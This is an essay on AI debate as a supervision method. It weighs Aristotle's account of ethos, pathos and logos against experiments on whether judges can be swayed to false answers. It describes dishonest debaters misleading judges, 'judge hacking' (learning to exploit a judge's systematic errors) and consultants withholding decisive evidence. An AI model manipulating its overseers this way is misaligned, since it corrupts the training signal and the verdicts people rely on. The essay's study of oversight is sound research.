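# Logos, pathos and ethos in AI debate: can rhetoric win a judge over to a false claim?

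## How an AI debate is judged, and when persuasion follows the truth

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer without help. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a language model, and usually knows less than either debater. Developers then train the debaters on the verdicts, hoping that false claims are easier to refute than to defend and that the training will therefore reward honesty.

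A judge who cannot check the facts may rely on the wrong cues, such as which debater sounds like an expert or tells the sadder story. Aristotle considered a speaker's character and an audience's feelings proper means of proof. The designers of AI debate hope that an opponent will make these appeals harmless. Several experimenters have found that presentation sways judges whichever side is right. According to some recent work, the greater danger is a plausible false argument that makes no emotional or personal appeal.

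### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been told, for example, to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from going easy on the other.

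The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches or the time of year, because the debate follows a single line of dispute until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. The debater who has no further answer loses.

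Debate is supposed to let a weak judge cope with strong debaters. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can let two champions play to the end and count the score. In their mathematical analogy, a judge who can do only quick calculations, and who checks one proposed answer at a time, can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

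The case for debate rests on a claim by its three proposers that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who gives a false answer risks being refuted, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The proposers say whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim depends on the judge as well as on the lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests treating the judge as a parameter of the game instead of a player in it, so that changing the judge changes which strategies win. A human judge's verdict might depend on how likeable the debaters are, unlike the score in a game of Go.

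Irving and colleagues noticed one form of this problem. In their game, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Alice should win, but the judge may still believe Bob's other point.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, so that they can count how often the true answer wins. The debater assigned the true answer is then called honest, and the other dishonest.

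### Why a false win is a bad training signal

A wrong verdict in one debate would matter little if it weren't also used for training. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language account of the proposal, calls debate "a way to get a training signal". The verdict becomes a reward, and training makes whatever the winner did more likely next time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of how a debate is judged. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model in a second role argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, held fixed throughout, judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, its writer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If the solution was in fact wrong, the larger reward has gone to an error and to whatever phrasing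 persuaded the judge, and the two scores don't show that the judge was mistaken.

Random errors of this kind are tolerable because they mostly average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. If a judge reliably overrates people who mention their credentials, training will teach debaters to mention credentials. Learning to win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, consider it a real risk with human judges too, since people rely on prior beliefs and intuitions that a capable debater could learn to exploit.

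Developers can't simply penalize lying, because they would need to know which statements were lies, and if they knew that, they would not need the debate. Human judging time is scarce, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. A model that predicted those verdicts accurately would reproduce the judges' weaknesses as well as their good judgment.

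The opponent is also present only during training. Once the system is in use, it can give its answer without a debate, and the user has to decide whether to believe a single model.

### Consultancy, and the three appeals

Researchers call that situation consultancy, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly compares it to ordinary use. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge, who can see both candidate answers, asks questions. The experimenters assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time, and doubled the expert's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

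Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more like the highly rated ones. Raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones end up rewarding whatever sounds true.

An opponent presents the other side's case to the judge and also answers the first side's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two roles with a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither speaker has seen what the other wrote. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation.

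In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle named three means of persuasion that a speech can supply. Logos is persuasion by the argument itself, whether it is sound or only seems sound. Pathos is persuasion by stirring the audience's emotions. Ethos is persuasion by making the speaker seem worthy of belief. In the vacation debate, Alice's point about the passport is logos. Asking the judge to picture two tired children at a closed check-in desk would be pathos, and mentioning twenty years as a travel agent would be ethos.

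Alice could say all of this whether or not Alaska was the right answer, so we cannot tell from the labels alone how an appeal affects the verdict. Knowing whether the means were fair does not settle it either, because an honest debater can manipulate a judge into a correct verdict and a dishonest one can assemble true facts into a false conclusion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, separate rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. They concede that there may be no bright line between the two.

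Persuasion is truth-tracking if it succeeds more often for true claims than for false ones, and this is the property that matters for training. The writer Scott Alexander calls a similar idea an "asymmetric weapon", which LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* explains as one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. Alexander counted logical debate as asymmetric, but not rhetoric. That classifies the appeals before anyone has measured their effects, and it overlooks that logos also includes arguments that only appear to prove their conclusions.

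### Measuring a judge of single claims

When a judge sees one claim at a time and accepts or rejects it, as in consultancy, the percentage of correct verdicts depends on both how well the judge can tell true from false and how readily the judge accepts any claim. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates the two. In one of its examples, from jury research, changing the definition of reasonable doubt altered jurors' willingness to convict but left their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent about the same.

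The theory supposes that each claim makes some impression of plausibility on the judge. True claims make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the judge accepts whatever clears a certain bar. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative c means a judge who leans toward accepting. In the form that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use for AI judges:

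d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The correct rejection rate is the share of false claims the judge rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims the judge rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

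Here is an invented judge who sees 100 true claims and 100 false ones, first plain and then with three different appeals added.

| Invented case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Appeal that lowers the bar for every claim | 90 | 57 | 66.5% | 1.11 | −0.73 |
| Appeal that helps only true claims | 90 | 40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
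| Appeal that helps only false claims | 80 | 57 | 61.5% | 0.67 | −0.51 |

With no appeal, the judge rejects 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.29. The first appeal cuts the rejection rates to 43% for false claims and 10% for true ones. Since z(0.43) is −0.18 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is still about 1.1, but c has dropped to −0.73. The judge therefore tells true claims from false ones about as well as before, but is much more willing to accept claims of either kind.

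The d′ measure corrects for the different rates at which the judge accepted true and false claims before the appeal. Simpler counts don't, and they would mislead here. The appeal led the judge to accept 17 more false claims and only 10 more true ones, which makes it seem to favor falsehood. But it also changed the judge's mind on half of the true claims it had been rejecting, compared with 28% of the false ones, which makes the appeal seem to favor truth.

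Accuracy is also a poor guide. It fell by 3.5 points, while the number of false claims the judge caught fell from 60 to 43. If nine in ten claims were true, the appeal would raise the same judge's accuracy from 78% to about 85%. Cai and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hide worse error detection in this way.

The last two rows have the same criterion, c, but one appeal helps the judge tell true claims from false ones and the other makes this harder, so c alone also can't show whether an appeal tracks the truth. On this measure, an appeal tracks the truth if it raises d′.

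Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and accept-or-reject verdicts alone are not enough to test this. If the spreads differ, an appeal that only shifts the judge's criterion can also change d′ slightly, so a small change in d′ may not reflect a change in how well the judge tells true claims from false ones.

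### Measuring a choice between two sides

In a debate the judge has to pick one side, so a general readiness to accept things has no obvious outlet. What counts is the difference between the two sides. A simple model of the choice is:

log-odds of choosing the true side = d + k × (appeal by the true side − appeal by the false side)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of one outcome's probability to the other's, so 0 means both are equally likely. Here d (different from d′) is how strongly the judge would favor the true side if nobody made the appeal, and k is how much the appeal moves this judge.

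Suppose d is 0.85, which gives the true side a 70% chance of winning, and one unit of the appeal is worth 0.6. If both sides use one unit, the bracket is zero and the chance stays at 70%. It rises to 81% if only the honest debater uses the appeal, and falls to 56% if only the dishonest debater does. In a closer case, with d at 0.2, a one-sided appeal for the false answer lowers the true side's chance from 55% to 40%, so the false side becomes more likely to win.

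Suppose a coin toss decides which side gets the appeal in the 70% case. Average accuracy is then 68.5%, only slightly below 70%, even though the appeal shifts individual verdicts. An experimenter therefore has to record which side used it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of debates about detective stories. Its regression codes the rhetorical treatment as +1 when side A has it, −1 when side B has it and 0 when neither does. The study never gave the treatment to both sides at once, so it measures one-sided use and doesn't test whether the two sides' appeals cancel out.

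The same arithmetic applies to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for differences in length and formatting to the regression behind the site's rankings. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emotional tone and emoji. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, in which case the length term includes some of the effect of substance. An estimate of k for ethos or pathos from votes alone would have the same problem.

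Emotional appeals from the two sides cancel only if three conditions hold. First, both sides must use the appeal equally. Training both debaters from one model gives them equal skill, but the false answer may still come with the sadder story, or the honest debater may not tell stories. Second, the appeal must work equally well for both. If it works better for true claims, k is larger for the honest debater and equal use helps the truth; the reverse holds if it works better for false claims. Third, d must stay the same, but emotion may change how the judge reads the arguments, and the direction of that change isn't obvious. Irving and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong negative emotions made people less likely to judge arguments by their prior beliefs.

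Besides matching an appeal, an opponent can expose it by answering it so that the judge stops giving it undeserved weight. Matching evens up the bracket but leaves k unchanged, while exposing lowers k. A debate allows both defenses, but double consultancy allows only matching, because neither speaker knows what there is to answer.

The question is when a judge accepts a false claim because of an appeal that the opponent cannot expose. "Because" means that the judge would have chosen the true side without the appeal, which rules out debates that the honest debater was losing anyway. "Cannot" rules out debates in which the opponent overlooked a good reply, since more training might fix those. The appeal may be of any kind, including logos. Theorists of debate already know of one case, the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a situation in which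 one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the other cannot efficiently refute.

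## Aristotle's case that character and feeling are proofs

In ancient Athens, as in AI debate, the people who gave the verdict often knew less than the people who addressed them. Citizens argued their own cases before large citizen juries, and any adult male citizen could speak in the assembly that set public policy. Plato thought a trained speaker could lead such audiences away from the truth. Aristotle, who spent twenty years in Plato's school as a student and colleague, took a more favorable view of rhetoric. In his lectures on the subject, he held that a speaker's character and an audience's feelings can be proofs, and that the side arguing for the truth usually wins if its speakers are competent.

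### Plato's doctor

In *Gorgias*, Plato (1925) has Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, boast that he often went with his brother or other doctors to see patients who were refusing medicine or surgery, and persuaded them after the doctor had failed. Gorgias adds that if a speaker and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the speaker would get it.

The same skill got patients the treatment they needed in the first case and gave the city a physician who knew no medicine in the second, so it doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. Socrates gets Gorgias to admit that the skill works only on listeners who are ignorant of medicine.

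Plato's Socrates calls rhetoric a kind of flattery and compares it to cookery that passes itself off as medicine. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys over which foods are healthy, he says, the doctor would starve to death. Later he predicts that his own trial will be like a doctor's trial before a jury of children, with a cook as the prosecutor. The cook tells the children that the doctor has cut, burned and starved them and made them drink bitter medicine, while the cook gave them treats. The doctor could truthfully reply that he did it all for their health. Socrates says this reply would only cause an uproar, and even Callicles, his opponent, agrees that the doctor would be at a loss.

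The cutting and the bitter medicine the cook describes are real, but he misleads the children by leaving out what the treatment was for, so they judge the doctor by the pain they remember. The doctor already has the right answer, so more practice at finding replies wouldn't help him. He cannot expose the cook's appeal because the children cannot see why his answer is a good one.

### Arguments for an untrained audience

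In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case (book I, chapter 2). A good speaker won't win over every audience, just as a good doctor won't cure every patient. Some means of persuasion, such as witnesses and contracts, exist before anyone speaks, and the speaker only has to use them. The speech itself has to supply the other three, which are ethos, pathos and logos. Christof Rapp, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, suggests there are three because a speech involves a speaker, a listener and a subject, and each contributes one.

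Aristotle calls logos, pathos and ethos *pisteis* (singular *pistis*). Some translators render this as "means of persuasion" and others as "proofs". The choice matters because a speaker can persuade people without proving anything.

Logos takes two forms, the example and the enthymeme. An example reasons from known cases to a similar one. Aristotle imagines a speaker warning that Dionysius means to become a tyrant because he is asking for a bodyguard, as Peisistratus and Theagenes both did before they seized power. An enthymeme is a deduction adapted to a public audience. It is short, starts from things the listeners already believe, and leaves out whatever they can fill in for themselves. To show that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows what the prize is there.

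Few of these arguments are conclusive. A fever is a certain sign of illness, but fast breathing is only a fallible sign of fever, since people breathe fast for other reasons. An opponent can accept that a man is breathing fast and still refute the argument that he has a fever. Aristotle thinks this is unavoidable, because people deliberate about things that could turn out either way, and because the audience he has in mind cannot follow a long chain of reasoning.

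### Trust that comes from the speech

For Aristotle, ethos has to produce trust through the speech itself, not through what people thought of the speaker beforehand (I.2). Even someone of outstanding virtue has to show it in the speech, and Rapp points out that a speaker can seem virtuous without being so. George Kennedy notes in the preface to a translation, *On Rhetoric* (Aristotle, 2007), that modern writers on rhetoric use "ethos" somewhat more broadly.

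Speakers earn this trust by showing good sense, good moral character and goodwill toward the audience (II.1). Aristotle reaches these three qualities by asking what makes people give bad advice. Some advisers lack the sense to find the right answer. Others find it but are too dishonest to say it. Still others are sensible and honest but don't care enough about the listeners to recommend the best course. According to Aristotle there are no other causes, so an audience will trust anyone who seems free of all three faults.

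This is a reasonable argument for trusting a speaker who really has the three qualities, although sensible and well-meaning people still make mistakes. It gives less reason to trust a speaker who only seems to have them, and a listener judging only by the speech may not be able to tell the difference. Aristotle's restriction makes ethos a skill he can teach, but it also leaves out the speaker's past record, which is harder to fake than a tone of voice.

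Aristotle says a speaker's character may be almost the most effective means of persuasion. It matters most where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided, so judges rely on character most when they have the least to check it against.

### Fear as an example

Aristotle defines emotions as feelings that change people in ways that affect their judgments, and that come with pain or pleasure (II.1). Jurors who feel friendly toward the accused think he did little or no wrong, while hostile jurors think the opposite. People eager for something pleasant believe it will happen. To arouse an emotion, a speaker needs to know people's state of mind when they feel it, toward whom they feel it, and on what grounds. Aristotle analyzes about a dozen emotions this way, including anger, pity, shame and envy (II.2–11).

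His chapter on fear (II.5) shows the method. He defines fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from picturing some destructive or painful evil in the future. The evil must be serious, so nobody is afraid of becoming stupid. It must also seem close. Everyone knows they will die, but they don't worry about it while death is far off.

Aristotle says we fear people who have both the power to harm us and a reason to do it, such as enemies, people we have wronged, and rivals for something only one of us can have. He thinks quiet and unscrupulous enemies are more frightening than hot-tempered ones, because we can't tell how close they are to acting.

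Aristotle says fear depends partly on a person's state of mind. People don't feel it if wealth, strength or powerful friends make them think nothing can happen to them, or if they have given up all hope. Fear needs some prospect of escape, which is why it makes people think about what they can do.

A speaker who wants to frighten an audience must therefore convince them that they are in danger. Aristotle advises pointing out that the same harm has come to stronger people, that it is happening to people like the audience, and that nobody expected its source, form or timing.

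Suppose a speaker wants a city to repair its walls. The speaker reminds the assembly that a neighboring city with a larger army fell last spring, that the attacker was an ally, and that the attack came during a festival. These statements are frightening, and if they are true they are also reasons to repair the walls. An opponent who thinks the danger is exaggerated can dispute them, perhaps by showing that the neighbor had sent its army abroad. Aristotle treats confidence as the opposite of fear, and the opponent can also draw on his account of it to argue that the threat is remote, help is near, and the city's rivals are weak.

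The opponent's reply works only if the fear goes away with the belief. Rapp infers that Aristotle thought feelings vary with what people believe, though the *Rhetoric* never sets out or defends such a theory. If an audience can stop believing in a danger and stay afraid, the opponent can convince them about the walls but still lose the vote.

The same fear would be irrelevant in a trial for theft, since the state of the walls has no bearing on who took the money. Pity is more complicated, because Aristotle defines it as pain at the sight of an undeserved evil that befalls someone else and that we might expect to suffer ourselves (II.8), and the jury often has to decide whether the accused deserves to be punished. Showing that the accused is innocent gives the jurors grounds for pity, but a defender who only describes the accused's weeping children is asking them to assume those grounds.

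### Why the truth should win

In the opening chapter (I.1), Aristotle says that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers who lost have themselves to blame. He thinks people have a sufficient natural instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it. In his view, speakers should learn to argue both sides so that they see the facts clearly and can refute an unfair opponent, but they must not persuade people of what is wrong. What is true and better, he says, is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

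AI debate similarly depends on the truth having an advantage. Irving and colleagues say it has one because a lie is hard to defend against a capable opponent, while Aristotle credits the facts themselves and people's instinct for the truth.

Aristotle can therefore answer Plato that the doctor loses because he never learned to speak to children. The doctor might have reminded them of a time when someone pulled a thorn out of their foot, which, like his treatment, hurt but helped. Rapp thinks Aristotle may have been telling fellow philosophers who considered rhetoric beneath them that it was naive to refuse to prepare for political and legal battles.

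However, the claim is hard to test, because whenever the true side loses, its defenders can blame the speaker. Disproving it would take a case in which the true side was argued as well as possible and still lost. Aristotle comes close to conceding such a case in the same chapter when he says that even the most exact knowledge won't easily convince some audiences, because instruction doesn't work on them. His remedy is to argue from notions that everyone shares, but this helps the truth only if those notions support it. Plato's children, for example, are sure that whatever hurts them is bad for them, a belief the cook can use more easily than the doctor.

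### The warped rule

The opening chapter also contains Aristotle's harshest criticism of emotional appeals. He complains that earlier handbooks of rhetoric leave out enthymemes and mostly cover how to put the judge in a certain mood. He argues that arousing prejudice, pity or anger has nothing to do with the facts, and compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Aristotle says a litigant has only to show that the alleged event did or did not happen. He thinks the law should hold litigants to this, and praises the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade speakers to talk about anything else.

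A carpenter who warps a ruler can no longer use it to check whether a plank is straight. Jamie Dow's *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2015) applies this idea to speakers and jurors, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A clear-headed juror's favorable verdict is some confirmation that the speaker was right, and even an honest speaker loses that confirmation by manipulating the juror. Developers who train AI debaters on verdicts have the same reason to want an undistorted judge, even in debates that the honest side would win anyway.

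Aristotle thinks courts are more vulnerable to irrelevant talk than political assemblies are. Members of an assembly guard against it because they are deciding matters that affect their own lives. Jurors decide other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction, and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He wants the law to settle in advance what counts as unjust or important, and jurors to determine only what happened, since no lawgiver can foresee that.

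Relevance rules did not end such appeals in practice. The Athenian jurors' oath had a similar provision, as *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes, yet the surviving courtroom speeches are full of the material Aristotle wanted the law to exclude.

### Arguments that only look like proofs

Aristotle returns to anger in II.24, where he lists apparent enthymemes, arguments that look valid but aren't. One of them is indignant language. A prosecutor angrily describes the crime in vivid detail without having proved that it took place, and the jurors infer from his anger that the accused is guilty. Aristotle calls the inference fallacious because nobody has given any proof.

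Most of the other entries involve no strong feeling. Demades blamed Demosthenes' policy for all the city's troubles because war broke out after it. A string of short, balanced phrases can sound like a conclusion even if nothing new follows from it. Another trick comes from Corax, an earlier writer on rhetoric. A weak man accused of assault says he is an unlikely attacker, and a strong man says the same because he would have known that everyone would suspect him. Aristotle accepts the first defense as a genuine probability and rejects the second, which he says illustrates "making the worse argument seem the better".

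Being argument therefore does not make logos safer than pathos. Aristotle says the same art must recognize both real and apparent proofs. Rapp compares this to Aristotle's logical works, which also include a study of fallacies. Rapp gives at least one innocent reason for teaching fallacies, which is that a speaker needs to notice when an opponent uses them.

### Do the first two chapters conflict?

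Aristotle seems to reject emotional appeals in I.1 and then accepts them in I.2 as one of three proofs. According to Kennedy, the *Rhetoric* seems inconsistent because Aristotle wrote its parts at different times and never fully revised the whole. Kennedy also finds Aristotle ambivalent about rhetoric, since Aristotle wanted students both to understand its dangers and to be effective in public life.

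Rapp's survey of the dispute includes a proposal from 1900 that someone other than Aristotle wrote one of the two chapters, and one from 1911 that an inept editor put them together. Jonathan Barnes suggested in 1995 that Aristotle wrote one to replace the other. Rapp counters that I.2 refers back to what I.1 says about emotions as if there were no conflict. Jürgen Sprute and Eckart Schütrumpf think the chapters have different settings: I.1 describes rhetoric in a well-ordered city, and I.2 describes what speakers need in less ideal ones. If they are right, Aristotle accepted emotional appeals as a concession to imperfect conditions, which is a much weaker endorsement than calling them evidence.

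Dow (2007), in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that in I.1 Aristotle is objecting to set pieces, not to emotions as such. A set piece was a ready-made passage for stirring up feeling that a speaker could insert whatever the facts were, and teachers such as Gorgias and Thrasymachus trained their students to use them. In the debate about the walls, a stock passage about weeping mothers would be a set piece because it could go into any speech, whereas the account of the neighbor's fall belongs to the case. Rapp similarly thinks Aristotle objected to writers who dealt mostly with emotions, relied on prefabricated formulas and neglected argument.

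Dow and Rapp therefore agree that the two chapters are compatible, but they disagree about what a *pistis* is. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that in ordinary Greek the word meant something that deserves belief, so Aristotle's three *pisteis* are ways of giving an audience "proper grounds for conviction". On Dow's account, a feeling can do this because it involves taking something to be so. Being afraid of Smith, for example, includes seeing him as dangerous. If someone asks why you think Smith is guilty, "he is dangerous" might be part of an answer, though "I was afraid of him" is not.

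Rapp puts argument at the center for a different reason. He thinks Aristotle considered it the most effective way to bring an audience to the judgment the speaker wants. Character and feeling mostly help by making the audience receptive to the arguments. For instance, a speaker might calm jurors who are too hostile to follow the evidence. Their calm isn't evidence, but it could help them reach the right verdict.

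Much of the disagreement concerns one sentence in I.1, which says that people are most convinced when they think something has been demonstrated. Rapp takes it to be about what works on audiences. Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, takes it to be about what gives people the most secure grounds for a belief. Dow argues that the claim about effectiveness is probably false, and that Aristotle didn't hold it, since Aristotle calls character nearly the most effective means and says that exact knowledge fails with some audiences. Dow also argues that Rapp's reading leaves a gap in Aristotle's reasoning. Aristotle uses the sentence to show that every *pistis* is a kind of demonstration, but this wouldn't follow even if demonstrations persuaded people best. These are good objections to Rapp's reading, although Dow accepts that one line cannot settle what the whole work is for.

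Giles Pearson has since challenged Dow's account of emotion. According to the lecture notes in the Berggruen Institute's *Aristotle on Emotions and Emotion Proof* (2025), Pearson thinks that fear of Smith is a painful response to seeing him as dangerous, and that seeing him that way isn't part of the fear. Dow replies that feelings would then have no content that anyone could assess as reasonable or unreasonable, and so couldn't be proofs. This reply persuades only those who already accept Dow's meaning of "proof". The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who has to answer a frightening speech, because on both accounts the fear depends on a judgment about Smith that they can contest.

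Even if Dow is right, a proper proof can still lead an audience to a false conclusion. Its grounds have to be good given the opinions the audience accepts, and Dow stresses that Aristotle, unlike Plato, doesn't require the speaker to know the truth. A speaker can reason correctly from a popular but mistaken belief, and arouse a fear that is reasonable for people who hold that belief.

Dow says Aristotle is optimistic about how often popular opinion is right. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that optimism is the wrong word, because the standards Dow finds in the *Rhetoric* have no basis unless Aristotle's argument assumes that truth is more persuasive than falsehood. If the reviewer is right, the case for character and feeling as proofs is only as strong as the claim that people usually recognize the truth when they hear it, which isn't true of the children judging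 Plato's doctor.

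## The case that an opponent makes such appeals harmless

Plato's doctor can answer the cook, but he is a poor speaker facing a hostile audience. In AI debate both debaters can be equally good speakers, so supporters of the method expect a reply to achieve more. When asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would also teach them to manipulate people, Michael (2024) answered in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that we have to rely on "the other debater pointing out those issues".

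The argument starts from symmetry: both debaters can make the same appeals. If Bob tells the judge he has twenty years' experience as a travel agent, Alice can claim the same, and when one model plays both parts, neither is more charming. But Alice has the true answer, so she can point to facts that support it, such as the date the passport will arrive. Bob has to invent his facts or leave some out. Alice can add that Bob's career has no bearing on the passport, and a judge who has heard both can discount the career and decide based on the date. In the simple model of a judge's choice, symmetry brings the difference in appeal to zero, the facts raise d, and Alice's objection lowers k.

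Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can also learn from an opponent's silence. An opponent who could refute a claim would do so, which makes an unanswered claim more credible even without a quotation to support it. A judge who hears only one speaker can't draw this inference.

Courts in countries such as the United States and Britain similarly rely on a committed advocate on each side to bring out the best evidence. Critics of those courts complain that the more skillful or better-funded advocate often wins. Michael and colleagues reply that in AI debate the same model can argue both sides, which removes the difference in skill. They leave open whether a judge who weighs two opposing accounts will find the truth.

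### Short debates did not help

The first experiments with human judges did not support this argument. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argue for one of two answers to a question about each. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three short passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, so those arguing for a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

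The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. They did best when they saw the selected passages without any arguments. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but this mistrust was unrelated to their accuracy.

Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so the setup was closer to double consultancy than to debate. The same group added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and gave the judges five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counterarguments. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the counterarguments helped.

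Michael and colleagues offer an explanation that is consistent with the theory. These judges could skim the story and may have learned more from it than from the writers. The writers also knew the exchange would end after one reply, so they never had to defend a weak claim for long.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them student debaters at New York University, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

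Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, usually by holding back the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage.

This is good evidence that an opponent supplies missing facts, but weaker evidence about emotional or personal appeals. The researchers read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes, often more than one per debate. They blamed the judge's bias or pathos (being persuaded by rhetoric and style) in 8% of these debates, and the figure for consultancies was the same. In 29% of the wrongly judged debates, the dishonest debater had played to a mistaken intuition the judge held. Only about 25 debates went wrong, so 8% is two debates. An old science fiction story also gives a debater little material for frightening a judge or arousing pity.

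An opponent also needs time to answer. In a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than people did, repeated its quotations, and was bad at lying. Judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

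### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage with AI debaters. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They wrote at the same time in each round and could answer each other from the second round on. The judge, either a person or another model, read the debate but never the story.

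The debaters could mark any passage as a quotation. A program then searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. A verified label guarantees only that the words appear in the story, not that they are relevant or that the next sentence doesn't reverse their meaning. The researchers had to instruct judges to trust only verified quotations, and model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

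Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. In the most effective method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which hadn't seen the story or been told the right answer, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The researchers ranked 20 such debaters in a tournament and then had each one debate a copy of itself. The higher a debater's rank, the more often the judge chose the true answer. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

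Supporters of debate have good reason to value this result. Rewarding debaters for winning will make them more persuasive, and here more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. Skill seems to have helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

But this skill was largely skill with evidence. Within each family of models, the stronger debaters used more verified quotations. Of the 16 human judges who gave feedback, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When the researchers examined the debates that people had judged wrongly, the most common problem was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages, which happened in 67% of them.

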